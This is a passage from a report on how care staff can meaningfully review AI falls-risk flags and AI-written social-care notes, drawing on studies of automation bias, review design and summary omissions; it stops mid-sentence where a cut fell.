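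These averages don't show whether review would help with a particular falls tool. That depends on whether the tool or the staff predict falls better, and on whether staff can tell when the tool is wrong. AONL's summary of the nursing experiment sensibly concludes that anyone testing such software should test it with the people who will use it.

### Missed falls and false flags

Accuracy gives a missed fall and a false flag equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. In the agency example, the software flagged 176 people, 18 of whom fell. Suppose the manager dismisses 63 of the 158 false flags, but also six of the 18 correct ones. Accuracy rises from 83% to 88.7%, but the number of people who fall without any extra help also rises, from 12 to 18.

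Let *M* be the average harm of missing someone who will fall, and *N* the average harm of taking precautions for someone who won't. The manager's review does more good than harm if 63*N* is greater than 6*M*, that is, if a missed fall does less than 10.5 times as much harm as a needless precaution. If the precaution is a medicines review, which takes some staff time, the manager should probably dismiss very few flags. If it stops someone walking alone, *N* is much larger and dismissing more flags makes sense.

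The manager also looked only at people with flags, so she could not have found the other 12. The calculation leaves out other things a review can find, such as Mrs Pryce's new sedative.

### Child-protection staff who caught wrong scores

The best-known evidence that staff can catch a system's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. From August 2016, software gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be taken into care or reported again. If the predicted risk of going into care was in the top bands, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", though staff could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

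A technical fault then caused the software to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores it should have shown and compared them with what staff did in 11,802 cases. Where the score shown was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others, so they had evidently noticed something the score had missed. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the decisions to investigate seem to have been good.

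Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of families with a "mandatory" label, and 57% of those wrongly given it. Outside the highest band, scores that were too high made little difference to their decisions. Still, staff investigated about 45% of families overall, so they might have investigated many of the wrongly labelled families anyway.

The study looked back at events, so it can't show why staff caught these errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that staff could still hear what the caller said and look up the original records, which were often correct when the software's inputs were wrong. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before they had the software. They saw only a number, with no summary that might have discouraged them from opening the records.

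A care home could have some of the same advantages. If a fault removed a resident's two recent falls from the model's inputs, a care worker who had helped her up would know that her low score was wrong. But the reviewer and the software would both miss falls that nobody had seen or recorded. The Allegheny data end in December 2017, 17 months after the county introduced the software, so they can't show whether staff who learned the job using the scores would do as well.

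A randomised trial in another American county provides stronger evidence that a score can help (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, teams of about five child-protection workers could see a risk score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, although the overall rate of investigations did not change.

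The teams didn't simply investigate more of the high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could give more attention to recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this relies on modelling, because the algorithm never made decisions alone for any group of families. A team of five discussing each family in a morning meeting is also very different from one care home manager working through flags between phone calls.

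### Evidence from UK social care

The experiments above tested radiologists, doctors, nurses, students and members of the public, and the field studies involved American child-protection staff, so applying their results to a senior care worker in a UK care home is an extrapolation. She may know a resident far better than a radiologist knows a patient, which should help her notice a wrong score. But she may have less training in weighing clinical evidence, less time, and less confidence about overruling the software.

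Interviews suggest that some UK staff would be more likely to reject a score than to follow it blindly. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed 13 social work professionals in early 2023. All of them opposed algorithmic decision systems, and many distrusted new technology because earlier systems had not delivered what was promised. They were more interested in tools that would reduce paperwork. Most had volunteered through their professional association or its contacts. Only five worked on the front line, and four of those had little experience of AI at work. The interviews are therefore better evidence of staff attitudes than of how staff would respond to a flag.

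By the summer of 2026, people in Lacey's discussions had the opposite worry, that staff would rely too much on fluent AI text and become complacent. They widely supported having a human in the loop, but asked what proper review and challenge would look like in a busy service. Both concerns may be justified, since a social worker who would reject a risk score on principle might still accept a well-written summary that saves her two hours.

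### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse by giving organisations an excuse to use bad software. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". All assumed that people could oversee algorithms, but most of the evidence Green reviewed suggested that they could not do so reliably.

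Green's second argument, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe staff will catch an algorithm's mistakes have less reason to ask whether it is good enough to use at all. Suppliers can also praise a tool for being more accurate than people, then answer complaints about its errors by saying people check it. His example is the Austrian employment service, which promoted the objectivity of an algorithm for assessing job seekers but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. A supplier of a falls tool could easily make the same two claims.

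Green also criticises a Wisconsin court ruling that allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a risk score, like a falls flag in social care, is only worth buying if it changes decisions, and somebody needs to show that it changes them for the better.

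There are good replies to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green mentions the Allegheny study only briefly, alongside evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse, and wrote before Grimon and Mills's trial. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts that the research is mixed, but treats this as a reason to work out when oversight is effective. The researchers who ran the Allegheny study also want designers to make mistakes easier for staff to spot.

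A care home can't lawfully or decently let software decide whether Mrs Pryce may walk to the garden, so its choice is between staff with the tool and staff without it. On average, people do better with AI than without it, although they often do worse than AI alone. Green could answer that this average includes many good tools, and that staff may do worse with a poor tool than with none, as the nursing experiment suggests.

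Green wants public bodies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then to obtain public review and approval before using it. He doesn't propose banning algorithms or removing people from decisions. A council could meet both requirements, but a home care agency with six staff can't hold a public consultation about its software. Its owner can instead ask the supplier how often reviewers corrected the tool's mistakes in practice and how often they overruled it when it was right. If the supplier can say only that staff make the final decision, the owner has no evidence that their review will make up for the tool's errors.

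## Designing the review from flag to recorded decision

A good review starts with a manager deciding, before any flags arrive, how many the staff can handle. Each flag then needs a reviewer, a deadline, the facts behind it, a conversation with the person it concerns, and a decision that someone else can check later. Researchers have tested several of these steps, but mostly in short experiments outside social care, so part of the design is based on common sense rather than evidence.

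### Setting the threshold by staff time

In the earlier example, software flags 176 of an agency's 1,000 clients each week. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flag, reading the notes and talking to the client or her usual carer, the reviews take 59 hours a week, which is more than one and a half full-time jobs. An agency with only 25 hours to spare should raise the threshold until the software flags about 75 people. If it leaves the threshold alone, staff will have to rush the reviews or skip more than half of them without anyone having decided which to skip.

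A higher threshold also misses more of the people who will fall. The table estimates how many, assuming that the scores of people who fall and people who don't form two bell curves of the same width. A real tool's figures will differ, so an agency should ask its supplier for a similar table based on the tool's actual results.

| Flags a week | Review time | Flagged and fall | Missed | Precision |
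|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 | 107 hours | 23 | 7 | 7% |
| 176 | 59 hours | 18 | 12 | 10% |
| 77 | 26 hours | 12 | 18 | 16% |
| 29 | 10 hours | 7 | 23 | 24% |

Cutting the flags from 176 to 77 saves 33 hours of review a week, but six more people fall without a flag. Finding those six would take the agency about five and a half hours of review per person. That may be worth it, though the same hours might do more good for clients who have already fallen.

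Fitting more reviews into the same hours is risky because it puts staff under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, found that time pressure didn't make people follow wrong AI output more often, but it did seem to increase the output's influence when they followed it. Clear cases of automation bias were rare, at about 7%, so the study could easily have missed an effect on how often it happened.

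An agency can save time more safely on repeat flags. A model that runs weekly will flag many of the same people each time, because their illnesses and past falls don't change. Someone whom staff reviewed a fortnight ago may need only a five-minute check for anything new, such as a fall, a change of tablets or several bad nights. If 100 of the 176 flags were repeats like this, total review time would drop from 59 hours to 34. A person should still make the check, since software that hides repeat flags could also hide a flag that reflects a real change.

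### Sending the flag to someone who can act

A flag sent to a whole team can easily go unanswered, so the software should send it to one named person on duty and name a deputy. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends that reviewers have suitable training and qualifications, a manageable caseload, enough time and the ability to influence senior decisions. For falls, the reviewer also needs to know the person or be able to reach someone who does, and to have access to the medicines record and the authority to reject the software's suggestion.

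The deadline for a review should depend on the period the prediction covers. In the agency example, 18 of the flagged people fall during the week. If their falls are spread evenly over the seven days and the reviewer waits three days, about eight of the 18 will fall before the review. A seven-day prediction therefore needs a review by the next day, while a prediction for the coming year can wait a week or two.

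A quick review achieves little if the next step is slow. Oncology News' *AI triage shows no impact on lung cancer diagnostic timelines* describes a randomised trial in which software moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue for reporting. Patients were not diagnosed any sooner, probably because of constraints elsewhere in the process. A falls flag could likewise make little difference if the GP surgery takes three weeks to review a prescription. In *How to keep it human in social care when leaping into AI*, an article for the software company Log my Care, Hussain sensibly wants every alert to lead to a safe and proportionate next step. A care home can agree these steps in advance with the surgery and the local falls service, and tell care workers what help they may offer the same evening.

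At Cera, regional service managers review alerts, according to the company's published outline of its process. A case study on NHS England's website says Cera's software used health observations and the free text of visit notes to estimate people's risk of a fall or hospital admission. After an alert, a manager compared the software's assessment with the care worker's written report, then decided what care the person needed and whether to involve other agencies. Comparing the two can show whether the software misread a note. But the software had already used the visit notes, so a manager who wants new information also needs to ring the care worker or the client.

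The software analysed data on 450 to 500 people a day and highlighted 715 risks between November 2019 and June 2020, or about three a day. By March 2025, according to NHS England, Cera's tool was used on more than 2 million home visits a month. It can produce 5,000 alerts in a day, which could amount to one for every 13 visits. If each review took 20 minutes, 5,000 reviews would take nearly 1,700 hours a day, the work of more than 200 full-time staff. The alerts cover illness as well as falls, and some may need only a glance. The case study is in effect Cera's own account, and it omits how long managers spent on each alert and how often they decided to do nothing.

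### What the reviewer should see

Hussain wants each suggestion to come with the reason it appeared, the data the software used and a confidence level. Murray wants the relevant source text on the screen as well. For Mrs Pryce, the resident in the earlier example who had just started a sedative, a useful screen would give the date of the first tablet and a link to the medicines record. It would also show that the last note about her walking was 19 days old. The age of the data matters because a model may still be using an assessment from before a hospital stay. The screen should also list important gaps, such as a missing record of her weight.

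Reviewers can misread a statement of how confident the software is. One of Hussain's examples, "High confidence; pattern seen in four of the last five weeks", means that the pattern is probably real, but a hurried reviewer could take it to mean that the person will probably fall. It would be clearer to write that about 10 of every 100 people with such a flag fell within a week, provided the home's own records support the figure. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating housing in which a model's confidence score did help people judge when to trust it.

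Explanations are riskier, as the trial with medical students showed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion gave the wrong answer significantly less often. Written reasons and highlighted passages did not remove the problem.

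Other experiments have had better results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong suggestions least when they were given full explanations, more when given partial ones, and most when given none. They could check the whole explanation against what was on the screen, which staff can't do in a falls review.

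The mixed results make sense if people check an explanation only when checking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this idea and argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A falls tool should therefore show facts that a reviewer can confirm in seconds, such as "sedative started on 6 May", with a link to the entry. A fluent paragraph about why Mrs Pryce is at risk would take longer to check and be easier to believe.

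Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give another reason to show facts before recommendations. Their experiment with 290 people compared a design that recommends an answer with one that helps people test hypotheses. Performance was the same, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide, and this changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were just as susceptible as novices. A falls tool could apply the second approach by listing the evidence for and against the tablets, the slippers or an infection as the cause before it suggests any precaution.

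### Recording a view before seeing the score

The first number a reviewer sees can anchor her judgement, so some designs hide the score until she has recorded her own view. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making a person stop and think when making a decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early and influential test with 199 members of the public in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared straight away. In the three forcing versions, people saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to replace.

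| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong suggestions made people much less accurate, and forcing them to think recovered slightly less than half of that loss. Forcing hardly changed accuracy over all the questions. The figures imply that, when the AI was right, people in the forcing versions were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. So forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

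The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than the other two. A message about the AI's confidence also made no significant difference. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited most. A tired manager may therefore dislike the extra step and gain little from it.

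Other tests of deciding first have had mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes one by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who decided first agreed with the AI less often, which is an improvement only when the AI is wrong. In another, by Green and Chen, people working with an algorithm performed better if they decided first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's view before or after giving their own. In their 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, those who gave their own view first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's view first did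 significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about 90%, so seeing its answer early was likely to help. A falls tool that is right about one flagged person in ten is much less reliable.

Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor's view can influence the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A care provider that uses a language model should therefore have it finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's notes. Otherwise the model may repeat the reviewer's opinion, and she may mistake this for independent agreement.

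Some evidence is less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a chatbot nudged people towards particular choices, such as a lower-rated hotel. A well-timed warning reduced the share who complied from 72% to 54%. A warning that also required a written reply did not significantly reduce it, although each group had only 30 people. *AI Watchdog* also cites earlier research in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias, and *Who Does What?* cites work in which it may have worsened automation bias.

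Writing down an opinion may also make someone less willing to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 occasions when people had first disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after accounting for which answer was right. The analysis covered only 27 people, and their confidence may have made them reluctant to switch whether or not they had written their answer down.

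There is also little evidence about what happens after months of use. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested these methods in single sessions. By her five-hundredth review, a manager may type "unsteady" in the first box without thinking.

Still, recording a view first takes little enough time to be worth trying. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added 92 seconds per case among doctors who followed the instructions, which would come to about two hours a week for 77 flags. In a falls review, the first view should describe the person rather than give a percentage. The reviewer could note what has changed this month, what might make the person fall and what the person would hate to give up. The software would then show its score and reasons, and the reviewer would record whether they changed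 that first view.

A reviewer who opens a flag already knows that the software has identified the person as at risk. The care home can hide this by adding a few people without flags to her list and not showing who was flagged until she has recorded her view. Reviewing the unflagged people also helps to find those the software has missed.

### Talking to the person and arranging an assessment

The reviewer then needs to see the person, ask how she has been and watch her walk if she is willing. In home care, the reviewer may be in an office 20 miles away but can send the client's regular care worker three or four questions for the next visit. Any precaution still depends on the person's consent or, if she lacks capacity, a decision in her best interests.

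This conversation does not replace the comprehensive falls assessment. According to NICE, an appropriately trained healthcare professional can do the assessment alone, or a team can do it with help from primary care, community services or a specialist clinic. A care home manager without a health qualification therefore has to arrange for someone else to do it, usually through the GP surgery or a falls service. In a nursing home, a suitably trained nurse might be able to do it.

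The assessment covers up to 16 items, depending on which are appropriate for the person. The table groups them and gives examples of what care staff could tell the assessor.

| What the assessment covers | What care staff might know |
|---|---|
| Medicines; alcohol misuse | Missed doses, drowsiness after a new tablet, how much she drinks |
| Heart and circulation, including blood pressure lying and standing; dizziness; neurological examination | When she feels faint, and whether the room seems to spin |
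| Gait, balance, mobility and muscle strength; ability to manage daily tasks | How she walks on a bad day, and what she now avoids for fear of falling |
| Cognition and mood; delirium (in hospitals and care homes only) | Sudden confusion or unusual sleepiness |
| Eyesight; hearing | Whether she wears her glasses and hearing aids |
| Footwear and feet; urinary continence | Loose slippers, sore toes, hurried trips to the toilet |
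| Diet, fluids and weight loss; osteoporosis risk; long-term conditions | Unfinished meals, weight records, earlier fractures |

Under NICE's guideline, a flag does not make someone who lives at home eligible for this assessment. The reviewer should ask whether the person has fallen in the past year and, if so, whether they blacked out or couldn't get up alone, because either would make them eligible. After a single fall without such complications, NICE recommends checking gait and balance. If the check finds a problem, the service should offer an exercise programme and consider checking the home for hazards. Someone who has never fallen can still ask a pharmacist about their tablets or have their eyes tested.

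NICE also wants services to deal promptly with the risks an assessment finds. The reviewer should therefore check a few weeks later that the person has had the medicines review or received the new glasses, because a referral alone doesn't reduce the risk.

### Making the decision

The reviewer needs four choices for each suggestion: accept, amend, reject or refer. Suppose the software proposes "assist with all transfers" for Mrs Pryce. The senior care worker could accept this if Mrs Pryce needed and wanted help every time she stood up. The care worker could amend it to cover only nights and mornings, or reject it because Mrs Pryce had already stopped taking the sedative. The care worker could also refer the question about the tablets to the GP, and amend the suggestion while waiting for an answer.

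The software should not preselect any of these choices, and each should take about the same effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Many products ask for a reason only when a reviewer rejects a suggestion, which makes accepting it easier. A reviewer should give a short reason whatever she decides. The software should not write it for her, because she could then accept both the suggestion and the reason without reading either.

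Managers should tell staff that they will not be in trouble for honestly disagreeing with the software, even if the person receiving care later falls. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) notes that the ICO wanted reviewers to have the authority to override AI and to be confident that they would not be penalised for doing so.

The software should also have no button that accepts or dismisses a whole list. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a manager carefully considers a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO regards only the successful candidate's application as having had meaningful human involvement. Similarly, a care manager who studies the top ten flags and dismisses the other 40 together has reviewed only ten people.

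### Writing the decision down

The reviewer should enter any change to the care plan under her own name, based on what she found and what she agreed with the person. For Mrs Pryce, she might write: "Drowsy until about 11 since starting a sedative on 6 May. Would like an arm to the bathroom at night and in the mornings. Walks to the garden alone after lunch. Bed sensor until 25 May, agreed with Mrs Pryce." A care worker can follow this entry without knowing that software was involved.

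A log separate from the care plan should record the AI output, the date, the software version, the data the software used, and the reviewer's first view, decision and reason. If "high falls risk" appears in the care plan, a social worker may later mistake it for a health professional's finding.

Every change needs a review date, especially if it restricts the person. On that date, someone should ask whether they still need the precaution, and the software should not withdraw help automatically. Mrs Pryce's sensor can go back in the cupboard on 25 May because a care worker has checked that she is no longer taking the tablets and feels steady at night.

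### When nobody reviews the flag

If the reviewer misses the deadline, the software should alert her deputy and then the manager on call, while the person's care stays as it is. Once the prediction period has ended, the software can close the flag, but should mark it "not reviewed" rather than "no action needed". Anyone who reads "no action needed" will think a member of staff looked into the flag.

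The manager should see the number of unreviewed flags every week. If 30 of the agency's 176 flags expire without a review, about three of the people those flags identified will have fallen. If the count stays high, the agency needs more review time or a higher threshold.

A day with no flags may mean that everyone is well, or that visit notes have stopped reaching the software. A short daily message, such as "No flags today; data received for 38 of 40 residents", can help staff tell the difference. Someone then needs to find out why data is missing for the other two.

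### Checking whether the reviews work

A provider can start with the override rate, the share of suggestions that a reviewer amends or rejects. A very low rate may mean that the suggestions are good or that nobody is reading them. A very high rate may mean that the tool is poor, the threshold is too low, or staff have stopped trusting the software. No single rate is right, so providers should not set one as a target. If managers required at least 20% overrides, staff would soon learn to reject suggestions just to meet the target.

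The rate is more useful for comparing reviewers with similar caseloads. Suppose a team usually overrides a quarter of suggestions and one reviewer has accepted all of her last 20. If she were working like her colleagues, the chance of this would be only about 0.3%, so somebody should go through a few cases with her. If she had accepted all of only five suggestions, the chance would be 24%, which is no reason to worry. Data Protection Report describes the ICO's 2019 position that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have assessed its output.

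A log of reviewers' first views shows how often they change their minds after seeing the software's suggestion. A reviewer who always records the same words first and then switches to the suggestion is probably not reviewing anything. The time spent on each flag is another clue, though a reviewer who knows a resident well may have good reason to be quick.

Only test cases can show whether a reviewer catches errors. A provider could give staff 40 fictional or past cases in a training copy of the software, 20 of them with a wrong suggestion, such as one that omits a recent fall or lists another person's medicines. The test measures the share of wrong suggestions that staff correct and the share of right ones that they make wrong. If a reviewer catches eight of the 20 errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%, so it is better to combine the results of several reviewers than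 to rank individuals.

People without flags need checks too. In the agency example, 12 of the 824 unflagged people fall each week. A random sample of ten would include one of those 12 only about one week in seven, so the agency would learn little from it about the model's recall. Checking the sample may still uncover falls that were never recorded. To measure recall, the agency should check, for every recorded fall, whether the software had flagged the person beforehand.

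Before relying on a new tool, a provider can run it in the background while staff carry on with their usual reviews, then compare the results. Hussain recommends this for quality checks and wants managers to expand the tool's role only once it regularly finds real issues without too many false alarms. In a falls trial, managers should also count the people whom staff found and the software missed, because leaving them out would skew the comparison in the software's favour.

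Hussain also wants software to learn from staff who mark alerts as useful or not useful. For falls, these marks are a poor guide because a reviewer can't tell a false flag from a prevented fall. The provider can help the supplier more by sending the reason for each decision, any mistakes in the data, what staff did and whether the person later fell. The provider must have a lawful basis for sharing this information, much of which need not identify anyone.

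Murray's safeguards for Nourish customers include testing each new feature on real cases that experts have reviewed, then sampling its performance after release. Murray also recommends documenting every update, obtaining sign-off and making it easy to return to the previous version. These precautions are sensible, but the article is a supplier's statement of what should happen and gives no test results. A provider can ask for the results and rerun its own test cases after each update, in case the software now makes different mistakes.

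### The cost in time and training

A first look at a flag takes twenty minutes, but Mrs Pryce's full review took about 90. If the agency sets the threshold at 77 flags a week and a third of them need another 70 minutes, weekly review time rises from 26 hours to about 56. Reviewing ten people without flags adds just over three hours. Reviews would then take about 59 hours a week, or roughly £61,000 a year at an assumed staff cost of £20 an hour, on top of the price of the software.

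A home with 40 residents would need much less staff time. If the software flagged the same share of them as in the agency's original example, staff would get about seven flags a week and spend just over two hours a week on the first look. Care home residents tend to fall more often than people living at home, so the number of flags could be higher. Some of this work would replace reviews the home already does, so only the extra time should be attributed to the software.

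Training would also take time. A half-day session for ten reviewers would use about 40 staff hours, and new staff would need it when they joined. Reviewers should learn what a score means, practise on cases with wrong suggestions, and know when to ring the surgery. They should also review some residents without any flags or scores, so that they can still notice for themselves when somebody is becoming unsteady. In the discussions that Lacey summarises, suppliers described offering initial and ongoing training, while councils asked for training suited to each role and practical guidance on checking AI outputs. Even if the supplier teaches staff how its screen works, the provider's own experienced staff need to teach them when to disagree with it.

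## Reviewing AI-written notes, summaries and draft care plans

A page of finished prose is harder to review than a risk score because it seems to need no more work. It looks like the record the reviewer would have written herself, it doesn't show what is missing, and signing it takes much less time than checking it.

Suppose a social worker records a 35-minute conversation. At 150 words a minute, the transcript has about 5,250 words. If she reads 250 words a minute, she needs three minutes to read a 750-word draft, 21 to read the transcript and 35 to listen to the recording. Reading only the draft, she can catch a wrong name or a nonsensical sentence, but she will notice an omission only if she remembers what the person said.

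AI-written text can also make it harder to check software's output against the records. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County seem to have caught wrong scores partly because they could look up the original records. If software writes the records too, a colleague who consults them later may find the same mistake there.

### From conversation to care plan

Mr Doyle, an invented example, is 81 and lives alone. A social worker visits to assess his needs and, with his agreement, records the conversation. Mr Doyle mentions that he nearly fell on Tuesday. The table traces that remark from the recording to the care plan of the home care agency that later supports him.

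| Stage | What it contains | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "I nearly fell getting out of the bath, but I grabbed the sink." He holds the worktop as he crosses the kitchen. | |
| Transcript | His exact words | The worktop is missing, because holding it made no sound |
| Summary | "No falls reported. Manages his own bathing." | The near-fall is missing |
| Draft assessment | "No history of falls. Bathes safely and independently." | "History" and "safely" are inventions, since nobody asked about earlier falls |
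| Care plan | "No help needed with bathing." | Nobody will help him out of the bath |

The summary is literally true, because Mr Doyle didn't fall. The assessment follows fairly naturally from the summary, and the care plan from the assessment, so someone who checks each document only against the one before it could approve all of them. The social worker needs to check her draft against the conversation.

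The mistake could also occur earlier, if the software transcribes "nearly fell" as "never fell". The transcript would then support the wrong summary, and only the recording or someone's memory could correct it. If the agency's falls model then uses these documents, the person's risk score will be too low, and a manager who checks the score against their record will find that the two agree.

### Transcription and inference

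Participants in Lacey's discussions for the Social Care Institute for Excellence distinguished transcription, which reproduces what somebody said, from inference, which adds an interpretation. They worried that some tools blur the distinction between what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. They also feared that AI could shape a professional's analysis even though the professional remained formally responsible for it.

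If Mr Doyle's summary includes "low risk of falls", the social worker may move on to his shopping and loneliness without considering whether he might fall in the bath. Even if she wrote her conclusions herself, they would still depend on what the software had selected for the summary.

Some products openly do more than transcribe. An AI note-taking tool at Ealing Council in London also produces recommendations and scans meeting notes to suggest actions for people's support needs (OECD, 2025). Participants in Lacey's discussions asked how councils could tell pure transcription from inference. The difference is easier to see in a sentence than in a product. "He nearly fell on Tuesday" reports what Mr Doyle said, while "he is at low risk" interprets it. Even a plain summary involves some interpretation, because cutting 5,250 words to 750 means judging what matters.

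The medicines regulator uses a different distinction for tools clinicians use to record consultations. The MHRA (2026) does not treat a tool as a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. It does if the tool is intended to support diagnosis or treatment. This may be a sensible way to decide which products need medical device regulation, but it groups summaries with transcripts, even though a summary can omit far more of what was said.

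The same problem arises in the civil courts. Society for Computers and Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. An assistant that polishes someone's notes might choose which events to emphasise or make a causal link sound stronger, and checking the final text for obvious errors would not show whether it had. Requiring a similar declaration in social care would be excessive because it would rule out most AI drafting, but checking Mr Doyle's assessment for obvious errors has the same limitation.

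### Details that summaries leave out

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports an experiment at the London School of Economics on whether AI-written summaries of care records differ for men and women. The records were descriptions of 617 older people's needs, written by social workers at a London council between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used a language model to make a second version of each record, changing only the person's gender, and excluded pairs whose sentences did not match. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 14,808 pairs of summaries.

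Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma did, and its summaries tended to describe men's needs more directly.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |

"Despite" often appeared in sentences about women who were managing well despite their impairments. Gemma also used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. These average differences are fairly small, but some individual differences were serious. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned a "serious fall and fractured bone" in his neck, while the woman's referred only to her current situation and healthcare needs. A social worker who saw only the woman's summary would have no reason to suspect that a fracture was missing. In another pair,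 the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

Invented diagnoses were rare. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original text, and found 18 cases, about one in every 1,600 summaries. The differences between men and women therefore came mainly from omissions. But this search could not detect an invented fall, or a false statement that somebody had never fallen. The models also worked from short written descriptions, and a recorded conversation in a noisy kitchen is probably harder to summarise.

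The experiment measured differences by gender, so it doesn't give the share of important facts missing from each summary. It also didn't test whether social workers would have offered women less care, though Rickman reasonably argues that councils might, since they allocate care by need. The models are also old, and Google replied that Gemma had since reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. A council buying a tool now can't assume that the tool shares Gemma's bias or is free of it, and should ask which model the tool uses and how that model performed in tests.

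### Errors that social workers noticed

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, studied transcription tools in use. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. The institute found that 85 councils were using such tools, according to the Christian charity CARE (2026), which also describes "gibberish" and false warnings of suicidal thoughts in people's records.

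A false warning about suicide could frighten a family and lead to an unnecessary urgent visit, but it is conspicuous enough that a social worker who reads the draft has a fair chance of catching it. She is much less likely to notice that the draft omits a remark such as "I nearly fell". Interviews can show which errors staff have seen, but not how often errors occur, and they tend to miss errors that staff never noticed.

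In *Scribe and prejudice*, an article about the study, Parker (2026), a member of the institute's staff, notes the lack of independent comparisons of the tools' accuracy and bias. The institute wanted the government to set up a centre to collect evidence from pilots of AI in public services. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute also wanted councils to specify the outcomes they expect from a tool when they buy it.

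A fair test of AI notes would also assess human notes, because a social worker writing from memory two days later forgets things. In a University of Oxford study of general practice, groups of GPs and patients will review recordings of appointments, then compare the AI summaries with the GPs' own notes. The same method would suit social care assessments, though the groups would also need to know what the social worker saw.

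### Swindon's savings and the time for checking

The best-known figures on time come from a pilot of Magic Notes, a tool made by Beam. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports that 19 social workers and a support officer used it at 184 meetings between April and July 2024, or about nine meetings each. Average write-up time fell from four hours to one and a half, which is the 63% reduction in administrative time that the council and the government both quote. The council says the shortened conversation took 35 minutes, while the Department of Health and Social Care says 30.

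The accounts differ in ways that affect the result. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* gives the earlier write-up time as "up to" four hours. If four hours was the longest time rather than the average, the true saving was smaller. Beam also calls the evaluation independent, but Socitm, an association for people who work in public-sector technology, indicates in *Magic Notes for adult social care* that the council produced it, using baseline time studies and staff surveys.

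None of these accounts states whether the 90 minutes of writing up included checking the draft against the conversation. It may have done, since 90 minutes is a long time to spend on a document software has already drafted. If it didn't, checking would reduce the saving as follows for a 35-minute conversation.

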